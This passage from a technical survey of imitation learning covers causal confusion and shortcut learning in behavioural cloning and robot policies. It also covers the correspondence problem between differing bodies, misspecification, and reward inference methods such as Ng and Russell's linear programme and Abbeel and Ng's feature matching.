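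The interventions were necessary because statistics from the recordings couldn't separate causes from false cues. In MountainCar, once the previous state and action were known, none of the three input variables added more than 0.03 bits of information about the next action, even though two of them were real causes.

The method needs inputs that can be separated into meaningful variables. When the researchers mixed the three MountainCar inputs together, the score after 20 questions fell from −140 to −165. The method also needs either a demonstrator who answers questions or a score for each episode, which plain cloning doesn't receive. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither answers nor scores. It finds false cues by varying the system's starting state, but it was tested only on two simple control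 tasks.

### The car that stays stopped

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found causal confusion in a realistic driving simulator without deliberately adding a cue. Their clone received a camera image, its current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". Sometimes it stopped, for instance at a red light, and never started again.

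A car that is stationary in one image is nearly always stationary in the next. At ten images a second, a 30-second wait at a red light gives 300 images, and the rule "if stopped, stay stopped" is wrong about one of them. More driving of the same kind doesn't change that proportion. Codevilla and colleagues trained clones on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and found that the share of trips that failed because the car stayed stopped rose with the amount of data. In most conditions the 10-hour clone drove best overall.

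They reduced the problem by also training the driving network to predict the car's speed from the image. This pushes the network to use visible signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space and traffic lights, and rely less on the speedometer. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the share of successful trips rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

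Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo had found a similar failure with real driving recordings. In *ChauffeurNet*, they trained a network on about 60 days of continuous driving. Its input was a map-like view from above, including a trail of the car's own positions over the previous eight seconds. The network could "cheat" by extending the trail. For example, it might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail showed the car already slowing down, and would then never stop when driving on its own.

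To fix this, they deleted the trail from a random half of the training examples, so that the network had to find the reason for stopping elsewhere in the picture. They also made up examples of bad driving. The software shifted the car by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then drew a smooth path back to the driver's actual route. Some of these paths ran off the road or into other cars, and extra terms in the loss penalised the network for doing either.

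In simulation, the final version recovered from all 20 starts in which the car was off-centre or badly angled, while the version with only the trail deletion recovered from none. When passing a parked car, the final version hit it 10% of the time, compared with about half the time for the other versions. On human driving held back from training, however, the final version made larger errors than the version with only the trail deletion.

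It is hard to tell how much of this came from deleting the trail, because every version compared had that feature. The final network responded correctly when the researchers added and removed stop signs in 20 scenarios. But when de Haan and colleagues randomly deleted inputs on their own tasks, this helped less than interventions did, and it improved results on only one of the three Atari games, UpNDown. The penalties for collisions and leaving the road also go beyond copying, since they amount to a small hand-written reward.

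### What more data can fix

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute that these failures are about causation. In de Haan's tasks the learner can see everything that influenced the demonstrator, so cloning would find the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent the demonstrator's policy. In the brake-light example, the ten moments when the driver brakes with the light still off are evidence against relying on the light, but the clone has too few of them or too little capacity to use them. On this view, the clone relies on a feature that predicts well in the recordings, but the feature's distribution changes when the clone's own actions affect it.

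To support this, they repeated some published tests in which cloning had done badly, including de Haan's, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks. On seven common benchmarks, clones trained on 25 demonstrations mostly came within the demonstrator's margin of error. Weak training therefore probably explains part of the harm that de Haan and colleagues measured, but it does not explain away the stopped-car problem, which got worse with more data.

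Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes according to what would fix them.

In the *easy* regime, the learner's network can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. The remedy is more data and a flexible enough network.

In the *Goldilocks* regime, the network cannot match the demonstrator exactly, but she visits every state the learner will reach, even if only rarely. Suppose the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as she does, its error rate on her states is $\epsilon$, one wrong action can cause a loss of at most $u$, and there are $H$ steps. Plain cloning can then lose up to $uC\epsilon H$. A simulator is enough to remove the factor $C$, without asking the driver any new questions. The learner drives in the simulator, counts how often it reaches each kind of state, and gives the matching recordings more weight. If the learner spends 100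 of every 1,000 moments facing a pedestrian with the light off, and the driver spent 10, each recording of that situation counts ten times.

In the *hard* regime, the network cannot match the demonstrator, and the learner reaches states she never visited. Reweighting her demonstrations cannot help, because they contain no data from those states. The quadratic worst case applies unless she answers questions about those states.

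The simulator method has a sound proof but little experimental support, because cloning did so well on the standard benchmarks that it left no room for improvement. The regimes are also hard to identify in advance. Codevilla's demonstrator was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian, including some that the clone's camera could not see, so no network with only the camera could have matched it everywhere.

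### When the demonstrator sees more than the learner

Spencer and colleagues agree that causal confusion is real and that cloning can fail even with unlimited data when the learner's inputs leave out something that influenced the demonstrator. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the brake light as such a case. A road hazard the learner can't observe causes both the braking and the light, so the light is a good sign of the hazard as long as the demonstrator is driving.

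Suppose the driver brakes on clear roads only when she hears a siren, and the clone has a camera but no microphone. At each step a siren starts with probability 0.001, and once started it stops with probability 0.01. If the clone can see its previous action, then with unlimited data it will correctly learn that on clear roads the driver brakes with probability 0.99 if she was braking a step ago and 0.001 if she wasn't. A clone that acts with those probabilities brakes exactly as often as the driver, about 9% of the time, but at random times unrelated to the sirens. The driver's previous braking was evidence of a siren because she could hear it, but the clone's own braking is not. More recordings would not fix this, because they would only make the estimates of the two probabilities more precise.

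Asking the driver whether the clone needed to brake would fix part of this. She would usually say no, and the clone would learn to stop treating its own braking as a sign that it should brake, but it still would not hear the siren.

Designers often give a policy memory to make up for what it can't see at the moment, such as the trees the aircraft had just dodged. But memory also reveals the policy's past actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the result the "copycat problem" and offers a remedy that needs neither questions to the expert nor practice, because it assumes from the start that the previous action is the false cue, whereas the method of de Haan and colleagues had to find the cue first.

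### Shortcuts in general-purpose robot policies

The largest current robotics models trained by imitation are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They often wrongly rely on the scene to identify the task. If the training data shows a robot putting spoons on towels at only one kitchen counter, and doing nothing else there, the model can identify the task from the counter without using the instruction. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*.

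*LangForce* (2026) found that instructions can make little difference to a VLA's success rate. On 24 simulated tasks, a VLA trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, and one trained with them in 47.8%. *APT* (2026) explains why training doesn't correct a model that ignores the instruction. Ignoring it can raise the lowest achievable loss by at most the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If there are two possible tasks and the scene indicates the right one 99% of the time, that uncertainty is about 0.08 bits.

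In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) investigated which features of the data cause such shortcuts. They studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. They told three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one laboratory's data. All three instead went to pick up a Coke can, a task from another laboratory's data.

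The recordings within each laboratory's dataset look much alike, and the datasets barely overlap. Suppose there are two datasets with no viewpoints or tasks in common, and let $D$ be the total variety of viewpoints and tasks inside them, measured in bits. Xing and colleagues show that the strength of the link between viewpoint and task, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$\frac{4}{D+4}.$$

When each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, $D=0$ and the link is perfect. If each has four viewpoints and four tasks, all equally common, $D$ rises to 8 and the link falls to a third. The viewpoint still identifies the dataset, but the policy must now read the instruction to know which of that dataset's four tasks to do.

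Variety helps only if it is independent of the task. In one simulated test, the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave every task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

They also trained π0, a widely used VLA, on a real robot arm with one object always filmed from one side and another object from the other. When the viewpoints were swapped, it succeeded 20% of the time. Adding recordings of a third object filmed from both sides raised this to 75%, while using software to generate the missing views instead raised it to 55%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a similar repair for a robot that pulled books from a shelf in the wrong direction because of the background colour. Finding the misleading demonstrations and rebalancing the data brought its success rate to 84%.

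The data are only part of the explanation. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) trained several VLAs on the same two tasks, with each task filmed from a different viewpoint. How often a model followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction depended heavily on the pretrained vision-language model it was built on. SmolVLA, one of the smallest, never took this shortcut, but the same design built around a different pretrained model often did.

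That resistance may not extend to other cues. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept a familiar scene but asked for a different object in it, and SmolVLA went to the place where the scene's original task would have sent it. Other models used the instruction as a shortcut and reached for the place where the named object had been in training. When an object was moved, the internal attention of one of these models, π0.5, followed it to its new position, but the arm reached it in only 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the direct route from the instruction to the actions raised this to 64, while blocking the route through the image lowered it to zero. So the model already had and used the right information, but the memorised location usually overrode it. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference (199 successful reaches out of 200), which is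 why ordinary tests don't reveal the problem.

In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) describe shortcuts in movement too, such as a gripper that closes on nothing and lifts anyway. They warn that more demonstrations of the same kind can raise the success rate without removing the shortcuts.

### Would a reward carry the same false cue?

Inferring a reward could fix the original brake-light failure. Suppose the learner knows how the car works and infers that the driver's reward includes a large penalty for hitting people. When it plans with that reward, it brakes for a pedestrian whether the light is on or off, because the light doesn't affect whether the car hits anyone.

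But the learned reward can also contain a false cue. The driver evidently prefers not to brake without a reason. A small penalty for braking fits the recordings, but a small penalty for having the brake light on fits them almost equally well. Both rewards produce the same driving in that car. If the bulb fails, the second reward no longer penalises braking, so a learner that re-optimises will brake far too readily. Practising in the original car would not expose the mistake, because the light and the brake always go together there. Practice can correct a learner's mistakes about what its actions cause, but not about what the demonstrator wanted.

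The most direct evidence comes from de Haan and colleagues, who also tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the best-known form of adversarial imitation. The learner practises with the classifier's output as its reward. On Hopper, adding the previous action to the inputs made no significant difference to GAIL. However, GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes, while their own method needed tens, and it did no better than chance on the Atari games. The Hopper result covers only one robot in one unchanged environment. Cloning plus a few trial episodes also solved the problem, so the practice probably helped GAIL more than the reward did.

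For the robot arm that always filmed each object from its own side, inferring a reward would probably not help at all. "Move the object that goes with this viewpoint" explains the demonstrations as well as "move the object in the instruction", and a robot that practised with the first reward would get better at the wrong task. Recordings of a third object from both sides would help a reward learner for the same reason that they helped the clone. (Even a correct reward can produce a policy that follows a false cue, if the cue and the goal never come apart during practice.)

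Hidden information is no easier for a reward learner to handle. Without a microphone, it sees the driver stop on clear roads for no visible reason and has to infer that she likes stopping or often makes mistakes. Even if someone told it that she wanted to let ambulances pass, it would still need a way to detect them.

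## What goes wrong when the learner cannot do what the demonstrator did?

A clone with a microphone could hear the sirens, and its car could then do everything the driver's car did. Many learners have a bigger problem, because their bodies can't produce the demonstrator's actions. A two-fingered gripper can't tie a knot the way a hand does, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for the gripper to copy the hand's movements.

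In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn ask which of the learner's states, actions or outcomes should count as the same as the demonstrator's. This *correspondence problem* arises even between people with similar bodies. If a teacher facing her pupil raises her left arm, the pupil could raise his own left arm or, like a mirror image, his right. Dolphins imitating people have fewer matching body parts. In experiments by Louis Herman, they wiggled their pectoral fins when a person waved her forearms, and lifted their tails when she lifted her legs.

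Nehaniv and Dautenhahn define a correspondence as two sets of pairs. One set pairs the demonstrator's states with the learner's, and the other pairs their sequences of actions. The two sets have to fit together: if both agents start in paired states and carry out paired sequences, they must end in paired states. The definition uses sequences because the learner may need several actions to do what the demonstrator did in one. The learner then looks for behaviour that minimises

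$$\sum_i d\big((y_i,t_i),(x_i,s_i)\big),$$

where $y_i$ and $t_i$ are the demonstrator's states and action sequences, $x_i$ and $s_i$ are the learner's, and $d$ measures how different they are. If $d$ ignores the states, the learner copies movements whatever they achieve. If $d$ ignores the actions, only the states along the way count, and if it looks at nothing but the last state, only the end result does.

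Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002), in *Imitation With ALICE*, studied the problem with chess pieces. A queen moves around an empty board, and a bishop or a knight tries to imitate it. If the queen moves one square to the right, it lands on a square of the other colour, which a bishop starting from the same square can never reach. The bishop can, however, reach a square next to it in one move. A knight can reach the queen's square in three moves, but strays two squares from the queen's path on the way. The knight therefore imitates perfectly if the measure $d$ compares only final squares, but the bishop may do better if $d$ penalises straying from the path.

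In these terms, behavioural cloning compares actions and reward inference compares outcomes.

### How two bodies can differ

Under Price and Boutilier's test in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning in Agents with Heterogeneous Actions*, the learner can duplicate the demonstrator's action in a state if one of its own actions leads to each possible next state with the same probability as the demonstrator's action does.

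When the learner lacks an action, as the delivery cart did, nothing it can do passes this test, whereas a learner with extra actions, like the cargo bike, passes it everywhere.

The learner may also have *the same actions with different effects*. Suppose the driver brakes 20 metres before a junction and stops at the line. A loaded van with the same pedals needs 40 metres to stop, so a clone driving the van and braking where she did ends up 20 metres past the line. A test on held-back recordings of her driving would show no error, because the clone predicts her actions perfectly.

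*Different sensors* are a separate matter. The clone without a microphone had every action the driver had, but couldn't tell when to use them.

Whether a learner lacks an action or has one with a different effect is partly a matter of labelling. If there is a wall to the learner's east, we can say either that the learner cannot move east or that its "east" action leaves it where it is. Price and Boutilier treat these descriptions as equivalent.

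### The block-stacking robot

*Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, gives an example in which the closest imitation is useless. A person shows a robot how to stack blocks. She succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and the rest of the time the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can drop them almost exactly as she does, so the closest imitation is to drop them.

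One standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

It is zero if $P$ and $Q$ are the same, and infinite if $P$ ever produces an outcome that $Q$ never does. The order of the two distributions matters.

Suppose a person stacks blocks quickly 95% of the time and fails 5% of the time, while a robot can only stack them slowly or fail. Christiano writes that the robot minimises the divergence between its behaviour and hers by always failing, which is true of KL(robot‖human). If the robot always fails, it does something she does 5% of the time, so the divergence is $\ln(1/0.05)=\ln 20$, or about 3.0. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, it does something she never does, and the divergence is infinite. KL(human‖robot) is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot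 never stacks the blocks quickly and the sum therefore contains the term $0.95\ln(0.95/0)$.

| Robot's behaviour | KL(robot‖human) | KL(human‖robot) | Finished piles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.0 | infinite | 0% |
| Stacks slowly half the time | infinite | infinite | 50% |
| Always stacks slowly | infinite | infinite | 100% |

Minimising the cloning loss amounts to minimising KL(human‖robot). Over whole trials, that loss is infinite for every policy the robot has, so it can't be used to choose between them. Discarding the recordings that the robot can't reproduce would leave only the ones in which the pile collapsed, and a clone trained on those would always fail.

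Adversarial imitation doesn't solve this either. GAIL roughly minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is always finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two. By this measure, a robot that always fails is closer to the person (0.59) than one that stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails 5% of the time (0.66), though the second is surely what we would want.

The example doesn't depend on the zeros. Suppose the person stacks slowly once in every 1,000 trials. The robot with the lowest KL(robot‖human) then keeps her 1-to-50 ratio of slow successes to failures, so it still fails 98% of the time.

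Scoring the outcome favours the sensible choice, which is to stack slowly. If each finished pile is worth one point, slow stacking earns 1 point per trial and failure earns 0, while the person averages 0.95. Christiano suggests that a designer could infer such a score from the person's behaviour, or have people rate how well the robot's actions reproduce what she intended. He considers falling back on a score reasonable, though he would like to avoid some of the problems of maximising one.

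However, the learner may infer the wrong score. "One point per pile finished within five seconds" explains the recordings just as well, but it makes slow stacking worthless. The person never had to choose between a slow pile and a collapsed one, so the recordings don't show which she would prefer. Someone still has to decide whether a slow pile counts as the same outcome as a fast one.

People often avoid this difficulty without noticing. Christiano observes in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that researchers tend to choose tasks their systems can manage and demonstrate them in ways the systems can imitate. If the person deliberately stacked the blocks slowly, an ordinary clone would do fine.

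### When the learner can almost match

The robot had no way to match 95% of what the person did. Even when a learner can match nearly everything the demonstrator did, cloning doesn't guarantee that it will perform nearly as well.

Foster, Block and Misra showed that cloning can avoid a penalty for long tasks, assuming that one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) examine what happens without that assumption, which they call *misspecification*. It arises when a robot sees less than its demonstrator, or when engineers train a small language model to reproduce the output of a larger one.

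Cloning can fail abruptly. Suppose a candidate policy behaves exactly like the driver on 999 trips out of 1,000, but gives zero probability to what she does on the remaining one. Once that trip appears in the data, training ranks this policy below any that gives every action some probability, even one that drives at random.

Cloning can also fail gradually, even when every candidate gives every action some probability. Rohatgi and colleagues measure the distance between the distributions of whole trips with the *squared Hellinger distance*, which stays finite even when the KL divergence is infinite. They construct tasks in which the best candidate is within $\epsilon^2$ of the demonstrator, but cloning chooses one whose distance is on the order of $\epsilon^2 H$, which grows with the task length $H$ up to a fixed ceiling.

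The recordings contain enough information to avoid this. A statistical method called the *ρ-estimator* gets within a constant factor of the best candidate whatever the horizon $H$, but it is impractical to compute. Methods that add up a separate loss for every step are practical, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the error of these methods relative to the best candidate must grow in proportion to $H$ in the worst case. This applies to online imitation methods too, so asking the demonstrator more questions does not solve the problem in general. They also show that, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can remove the dependence on $H$ for one simple family of models.

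### Learning from a demonstrator without copying her

Price and Boutilier took a different approach in the early 2000s. Their learner has its own reward from the start, and it watches the demonstrator, whom they call the *mentor*, to find out what is possible. The mentor may even be pursuing a different goal. The learner sees which states the mentor passes through but not which actions it takes, and estimates $T_m(s' \mid s)$, the probability that the mentor goes from $s$ to $s'$. It then estimates the value of each state as

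$$V(s)=R(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V(s'),\ \sum_{s'}T_m(s'\mid s)V(s')\Big\}.$$

The first sum is the estimated value of the learner's own best action. The second is the value of going where the mentor goes. If the learner can duplicate all of the mentor's actions, the second sum adds nothing in the long run, because one of the learner's own actions has the same value. But it helps early on, when the learner knows from watching that it can reach a good state and hasn't yet learned how.

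If the learner can't duplicate the mentor's action, the second sum is too high. The learner keeps returning to a state because of a move it can never make. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, Price and Boutilier's longer account of the work, calls this "lock-up".

In one demonstration of the problem, agents had to get from the upper-left corner of a 10-by-10 grid to the lower-right. The mentor could move north, south, east and west. The learners could move north, south, north-east and south-west, so they had to replace each step east with two moves, such as north-east and then south. The mentor's shortest route took 18 moves and a learner's took 27. A learner that assumed it could do whatever the mentor did often got stuck trying to go east, and escaped only because 5% of its actions went astray at random. It reached the goal now and then, but in the long run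 it did worse than a learner that had never watched the mentor.

The remedy is a *feasibility test*. In each state, the learner compares the mentor's transition probabilities with those of each of its own actions. It assumes that the mentor's move is feasible until it is statistically confident that none of its own actions has the same probabilities, and then it drops the second sum in that state. If the assumption is wrong, the learner keeps returning to the state because its value is inflated, and so collects the data needed for the test. On the grid, the learner with this test reached its best possible performance sooner than either of the others.

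The test also worked when the learner and the mentor had the same body but different surroundings. In one maze, obstacles blocked all but two of the states the mentor visited, and the learner built its own route alongside the mentor's. But watching the mentor gave it only a marginal advantage there over learning alone.

Dropping the second sum has a cost. The high value of the states beyond the impossible move no longer reaches the states before it, so the learner may lose interest in that whole direction. Price and Boutilier therefore added *k-step repair*:

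1. When a move turns out to be infeasible, the learner checks whether it already knows a path of at most $k$ steps to a later point on the mentor's route.
2. If it does, it drops the mentor's move and relies on that path.
3. If it doesn't, it keeps the mentor's move in its estimate for the time being, and explores nearby with a random walk.
4. After $n$ failed attempts, it gives up on the move for good.

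In a test of this, a river three steps wide lay between the start and the goal. Each step in the river lost 0.2 points, and reaching the goal earned 1 point. The mentor walked along the bank and then crossed by moving east. The learner could not move east, but it could cross diagonally, which also took three river steps and lost the same 0.6 points. With only the feasibility test, the learner entered the river, concluded that the mentor's move was impossible, and avoided the river from then on. With repair and $k=3$, it kept exploring and losing points until it found a way across, then quickly settled on the best route. A learner with no mentor found the goal in only one of ten runs.

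These are tiny worlds designed to show the mechanisms, and the learner already knew its reward. They therefore support one part of the case for rewards, that a learner that knows its reward can benefit from a demonstrator it can't copy. They provide no evidence about whether a learner could have inferred that reward from watching.

### Finding out which mistakes are costly

In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study learners that must also infer the reward. They start from the premise that a learner that can't match the demonstrator everywhere has to make some mistakes, so it should make ones that do little harm.

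Suppose a robot's policy is too crude to copy two of a person's movements accurately, and has to be sloppy in one of them. One puts a cup in the middle of a wide shelf and the other puts it on a narrow ledge. If both movements appear equally often in the recordings, the cloning loss may be the same whichever one the robot gets wrong. Once the robot tries them, it finds that being two centimetres off is harmless on the shelf and breaks the cup on the ledge. This is why Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that such a learner needs practice. (An accurate model of the dynamics could serve the same purpose, as could a demonstrator who says how costly each mistake would be.)

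They set up the problem as a game:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{r}\ \big[J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi,r)\big].$$

Here $J(\pi,r)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ collects under reward function $r$, and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. The algorithm alternates between looking for the reward on which the demonstrator most outscores the learner and improving the learner's policy on that reward. The aim is a policy that does nearly as well as the demonstrator on every reward in a chosen class. For driving, the class might include rewards for keeping to the centre of the lane and for obeying the speed limit.

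The improvement step can be impractically slow. In the worst case, good behaviour lies at the end of only one path through a branching tree, and 20 two-way choices give about a million paths to search. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a proof by Jia and others that the search can take this long even if the demonstrator will rate any action in any state. She rates each action as if she would act afterwards, so her ratings may be of little use for finding routes that suit the learner.

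Earlier work had made the search faster by starting practice runs from states in the demonstrations. A robot that begins one step before the goal soon learns the last step, and can then work backwards. But this can waste effort if the learner's body differs from the demonstrator's. A humanoid might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point itself.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give a condition under which practice from the demonstrator's states is still enough. Take any policy the learner might have and any reward in the class. At the demonstrator's states, work out how much the learner could gain by switching to the best action of all, including actions that none of its policies would choose. Then work out how much it could gain by switching to the best policy it actually has. The *policy completeness error* $\epsilon_\Pi$ is the largest gap between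 these two gains over all such policies and rewards. With unlimited demonstrations, the learner's shortfall in total reward is at most

$$H\epsilon_\Pi + H^2\epsilon + H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{n}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error of the practice step, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of rewards in the class, and $n$ is the number of rounds. More practice can shrink the second and third terms, but not the first. If $\epsilon_\Pi$ is 0.05 and each step is worth at most one point, the first term is 5 points in a task of 100 steps and 10 points in a task of 200, so the damage grows only linearly.

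This condition is easier to meet than a requirement to copy the demonstrator exactly. If the only reward in the class counts finished piles, the block-stacking robot can meet the condition, since a slow pile earns as much reward as a fast one. If the class also contains the reward for piles finished within five seconds, the gap is large and the guarantee is weak. The guarantee therefore depends on what the designers assume the demonstrator might have wanted. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that their condition doesn't capture whether a policy can recover from a mistake, which matters in tasks where one mistake is fatal.

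If the learner cannot reach the demonstrator's states, they recommend practising from states that a good policy *for the learner* would visit. Mediocre demonstrations by a robot with the same body as the learner could supply such states, and may be more useful for this purpose than excellent demonstrations by a person.

The researchers tested the idea with a simulated four-legged "ant" in a maze. The demonstrator reached the goal along one corridor. In the learner's maze that corridor was blocked and another was open, so the two routes shared little more than the start and the goal. Of the three reward-inference methods tested, only the one in which the learner practised from states suited to it solved the maze. The other two, with practice from the ordinary start or from the demonstrator's states, failed. In other tests the researchers changed the bodies of the ant and of a simulated humanoid.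 For example, they enlarged the ant's leg segments by 38% and shifted the ranges of its joints by ten degrees. Practice from suitable states also sped up learning in these tests, and clones did badly in all the tests.

I don't think the maze result clearly shows that reward inference works better than cloning. The suitable states came from a policy that had already learned to solve the learner's own maze. The comparison included a clone of the demonstrator and a clone trained on a mixture of the demonstrator's data and this policy's, but no clone of this policy alone, which might well have reached the goal. The researchers also made the inferred reward depend only on the ant's position along one axis of the maze, because the two routes differed along the other. That was sensible, but it means they solved the correspondence problem by hand.

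### When the learner is the more capable one

If the learner can do more than the demonstrator, it can copy her perfectly, but a perfect copy earns exactly her expected return under any reward, even when the learner could earn more.

An imperfect copy can do slightly better than the demonstrator. A driver who takes the five-minute main road on 90% of mornings and the seven-minute lane on the rest averages 5.2 minutes. A clone that always takes her most common route skips the detours and averages 5. If she had taken the lane on most mornings, though, the clone would always take the lane and be slower than she is. In either case, a clone on a cargo bike would not find the four-minute footpath, because it chooses only among the routes she took.

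Several demonstrators can raise the limit. In one of Price and Boutilier's experiments, the learner watched two mentors, neither of which travelled from the learner's start to its goal. It combined useful parts of both routes with some exploration of its own, and learned much faster than it did without the mentors. In another experiment, the learner had settled on a long, safe route when it saw a mentor with a different start and goal use a risky shortcut. Adopting the shortcut nearly doubled the rate at which the learner reached its goal. In both cases, the learner needed its own reward to judge which parts of the mentors' behaviour were worth using.

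An *inferred* reward can remove the limit too, but only if the learner accounts for what the demonstrator was able to do. The driver never used the footpath because her car doesn't fit on it. If the learner wrongly assumes that she had the bike's options and chose the best one, it will conclude that she dislikes footpaths enough to accept a journey at least one minute longer to avoid them. It will then avoid the footpath too.

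Methods that try to do well on a whole class of rewards can also bring back the limit. Suppose the class in the game above contains two rewards, "minus one per minute" and "plus one per minute on the main road". If the bike takes the footpath, it scores one point more than the driver on the first reward and five points fewer on the second. If it takes the main road, and is as fast there as her car, it matches her score on both. Since the game counts only the learner's worst shortfall, the best policy is to copy her route. The bike will take the footpath only if the designers rule out that she drives on the main road for its own sake.

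In his Arbital essay, Christiano suggests raising the limit by improving the demonstrator instead. Robots already do many things that a person steering them by hand would find very difficult. The person could therefore demonstrate with the help of an AI that handles the basic movements, and a second AI could learn to copy what the pair does.

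## How is a reward inferred, and does it beat copying in the same environment?

Most of the examples so far gave the learner the right reward. A real learner has to estimate it from recordings. The optimality condition that Ng and Russell proved in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) is not enough for that, because a reward of zero everywhere satisfies it. They therefore added a way to choose among the rewards that satisfy the condition.

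### Ng and Russell's linear programme

Suppose we know the demonstrator's action $a_1$ in every state, as well as all the transition probabilities. We would like a reward that makes her actions clearly better than the alternatives, and not merely as good. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) express this as a search for the $R$ that maximises

$$\sum_s\sum_{a\neq a_1}\big[(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\big](s)-\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|,$$

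subject to the optimality condition and a limit $|R(s)|\le R_{\max}$. The double sum adds up how much better off she is after her own action than after each alternative. Without the limit, we could make that sum as large as we liked by multiplying $R$ by a bigger number. The last term favours rewards that are zero in most states. Since every part is linear in $R$ (once we rewrite the absolute values), standard software for linear programmes can solve the problem.

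Take a driver who always chooses the main road over the lane, and treat each road as a single state. With $R_{\max}=1$, the objective comes down to

$$R(\text{main})-R(\text{lane})-\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|.$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, the best reward is +1 on the main road, −1 on the lane and 0 elsewhere. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it is 0 everywhere. Neither reward depends on minutes, so neither gives a sensible value for a road the driver has never seen.

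The programme also requires the demonstrator's complete policy, which recordings rarely supply. Ng and Russell had another version that works from sampled trips and treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, as The Gradient explains. The Brown slides describe that algorithm as an important first step but not very practical.

### Matching feature totals

In 2004 Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform as well as the demonstrator without identifying her reward. They assume that it has the form $w\cdot\phi(s)$, where the features $\phi$ are known and the weights $w$ are not. For any policy $\pi$, let

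$$\mu(\pi)=E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big]$$

be the expected total of each feature over a trip. The expected return is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, so the totals are all that matters about a policy. If the learner's totals are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's totals $\mu_E$, then

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E|\le\|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|\le\epsilon$$

for every weight vector of length at most 1. The learner does nearly as well as she does whichever of those weights is hers. The simpler of their two algorithms works like this:

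1. Estimate $\mu_E$ from the demonstrations. Pick any starting policy and call its totals $\bar\mu$.
2. Set the weights to $w=\mu_E-\bar\mu$, which rewards whatever the learner has too little of and penalises whatever it has too much of.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and work out its totals $\mu$.
4. Move $\bar\mu$ along the straight line towards $\mu$, stopping at the point nearest $\mu_E$. Return to step 2 unless the remaining distance is below $\epsilon$.

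The result is a mixture of the policies found during learning. At the start of each trip, the learner picks one of them at random, with suitable probabilities, and follows it for the whole trip.

We can work one update for the driver who took the five-minute main road on 90% of mornings and the seven-minute lane on the rest. Let the features be minutes on the main road and minutes on the lane, with no discounting and no other routes. Her average totals are $\mu_E=(4.5,\,0.7)$. Suppose the learner starts with the lane, so $\bar\mu=(0,7)$. The new weights are

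$$w=(4.5,\,0.7)-(0,\,7)=(4.5,\,-6.3).$$

Under these weights the main road earns $5\times4.5=22.5$ and the lane earns $7\times(-6.3)=-44.1$, so step 3 returns the main road, with totals $(5,0)$. The point nine-tenths of the way from $(0,7)$ to $(5,0)$ is $(4.5,\,0.7)$, so the distance falls from 7.7 to zero in one update. The learner now takes the main road on 90% of trips. If the driver's real goal is to save time, she and the learner both average −5.2.

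The weights, however, are badly wrong. They give the learner 4.5 points for every minute it spends on the main road, whereas the driver would rather spend less time there. Abbeel and Ng say that their guarantee depends on matching the totals, not on recovering the true reward. The learner also reproduces the driver's detours, just as a clone would.

Abbeel and Ng compared feature matching with copying on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. They divided the grid into 64 blocks, put rewards in a few of them, and gave the learner one feature per block. One copier repeated the demonstrator's action in cells where it had seen her act and moved at random elsewhere. Two others learned a single rule for each block, which helped early on but was too crude to ever equal the demonstrator's performance. Feature matching approached her performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than copying needed.

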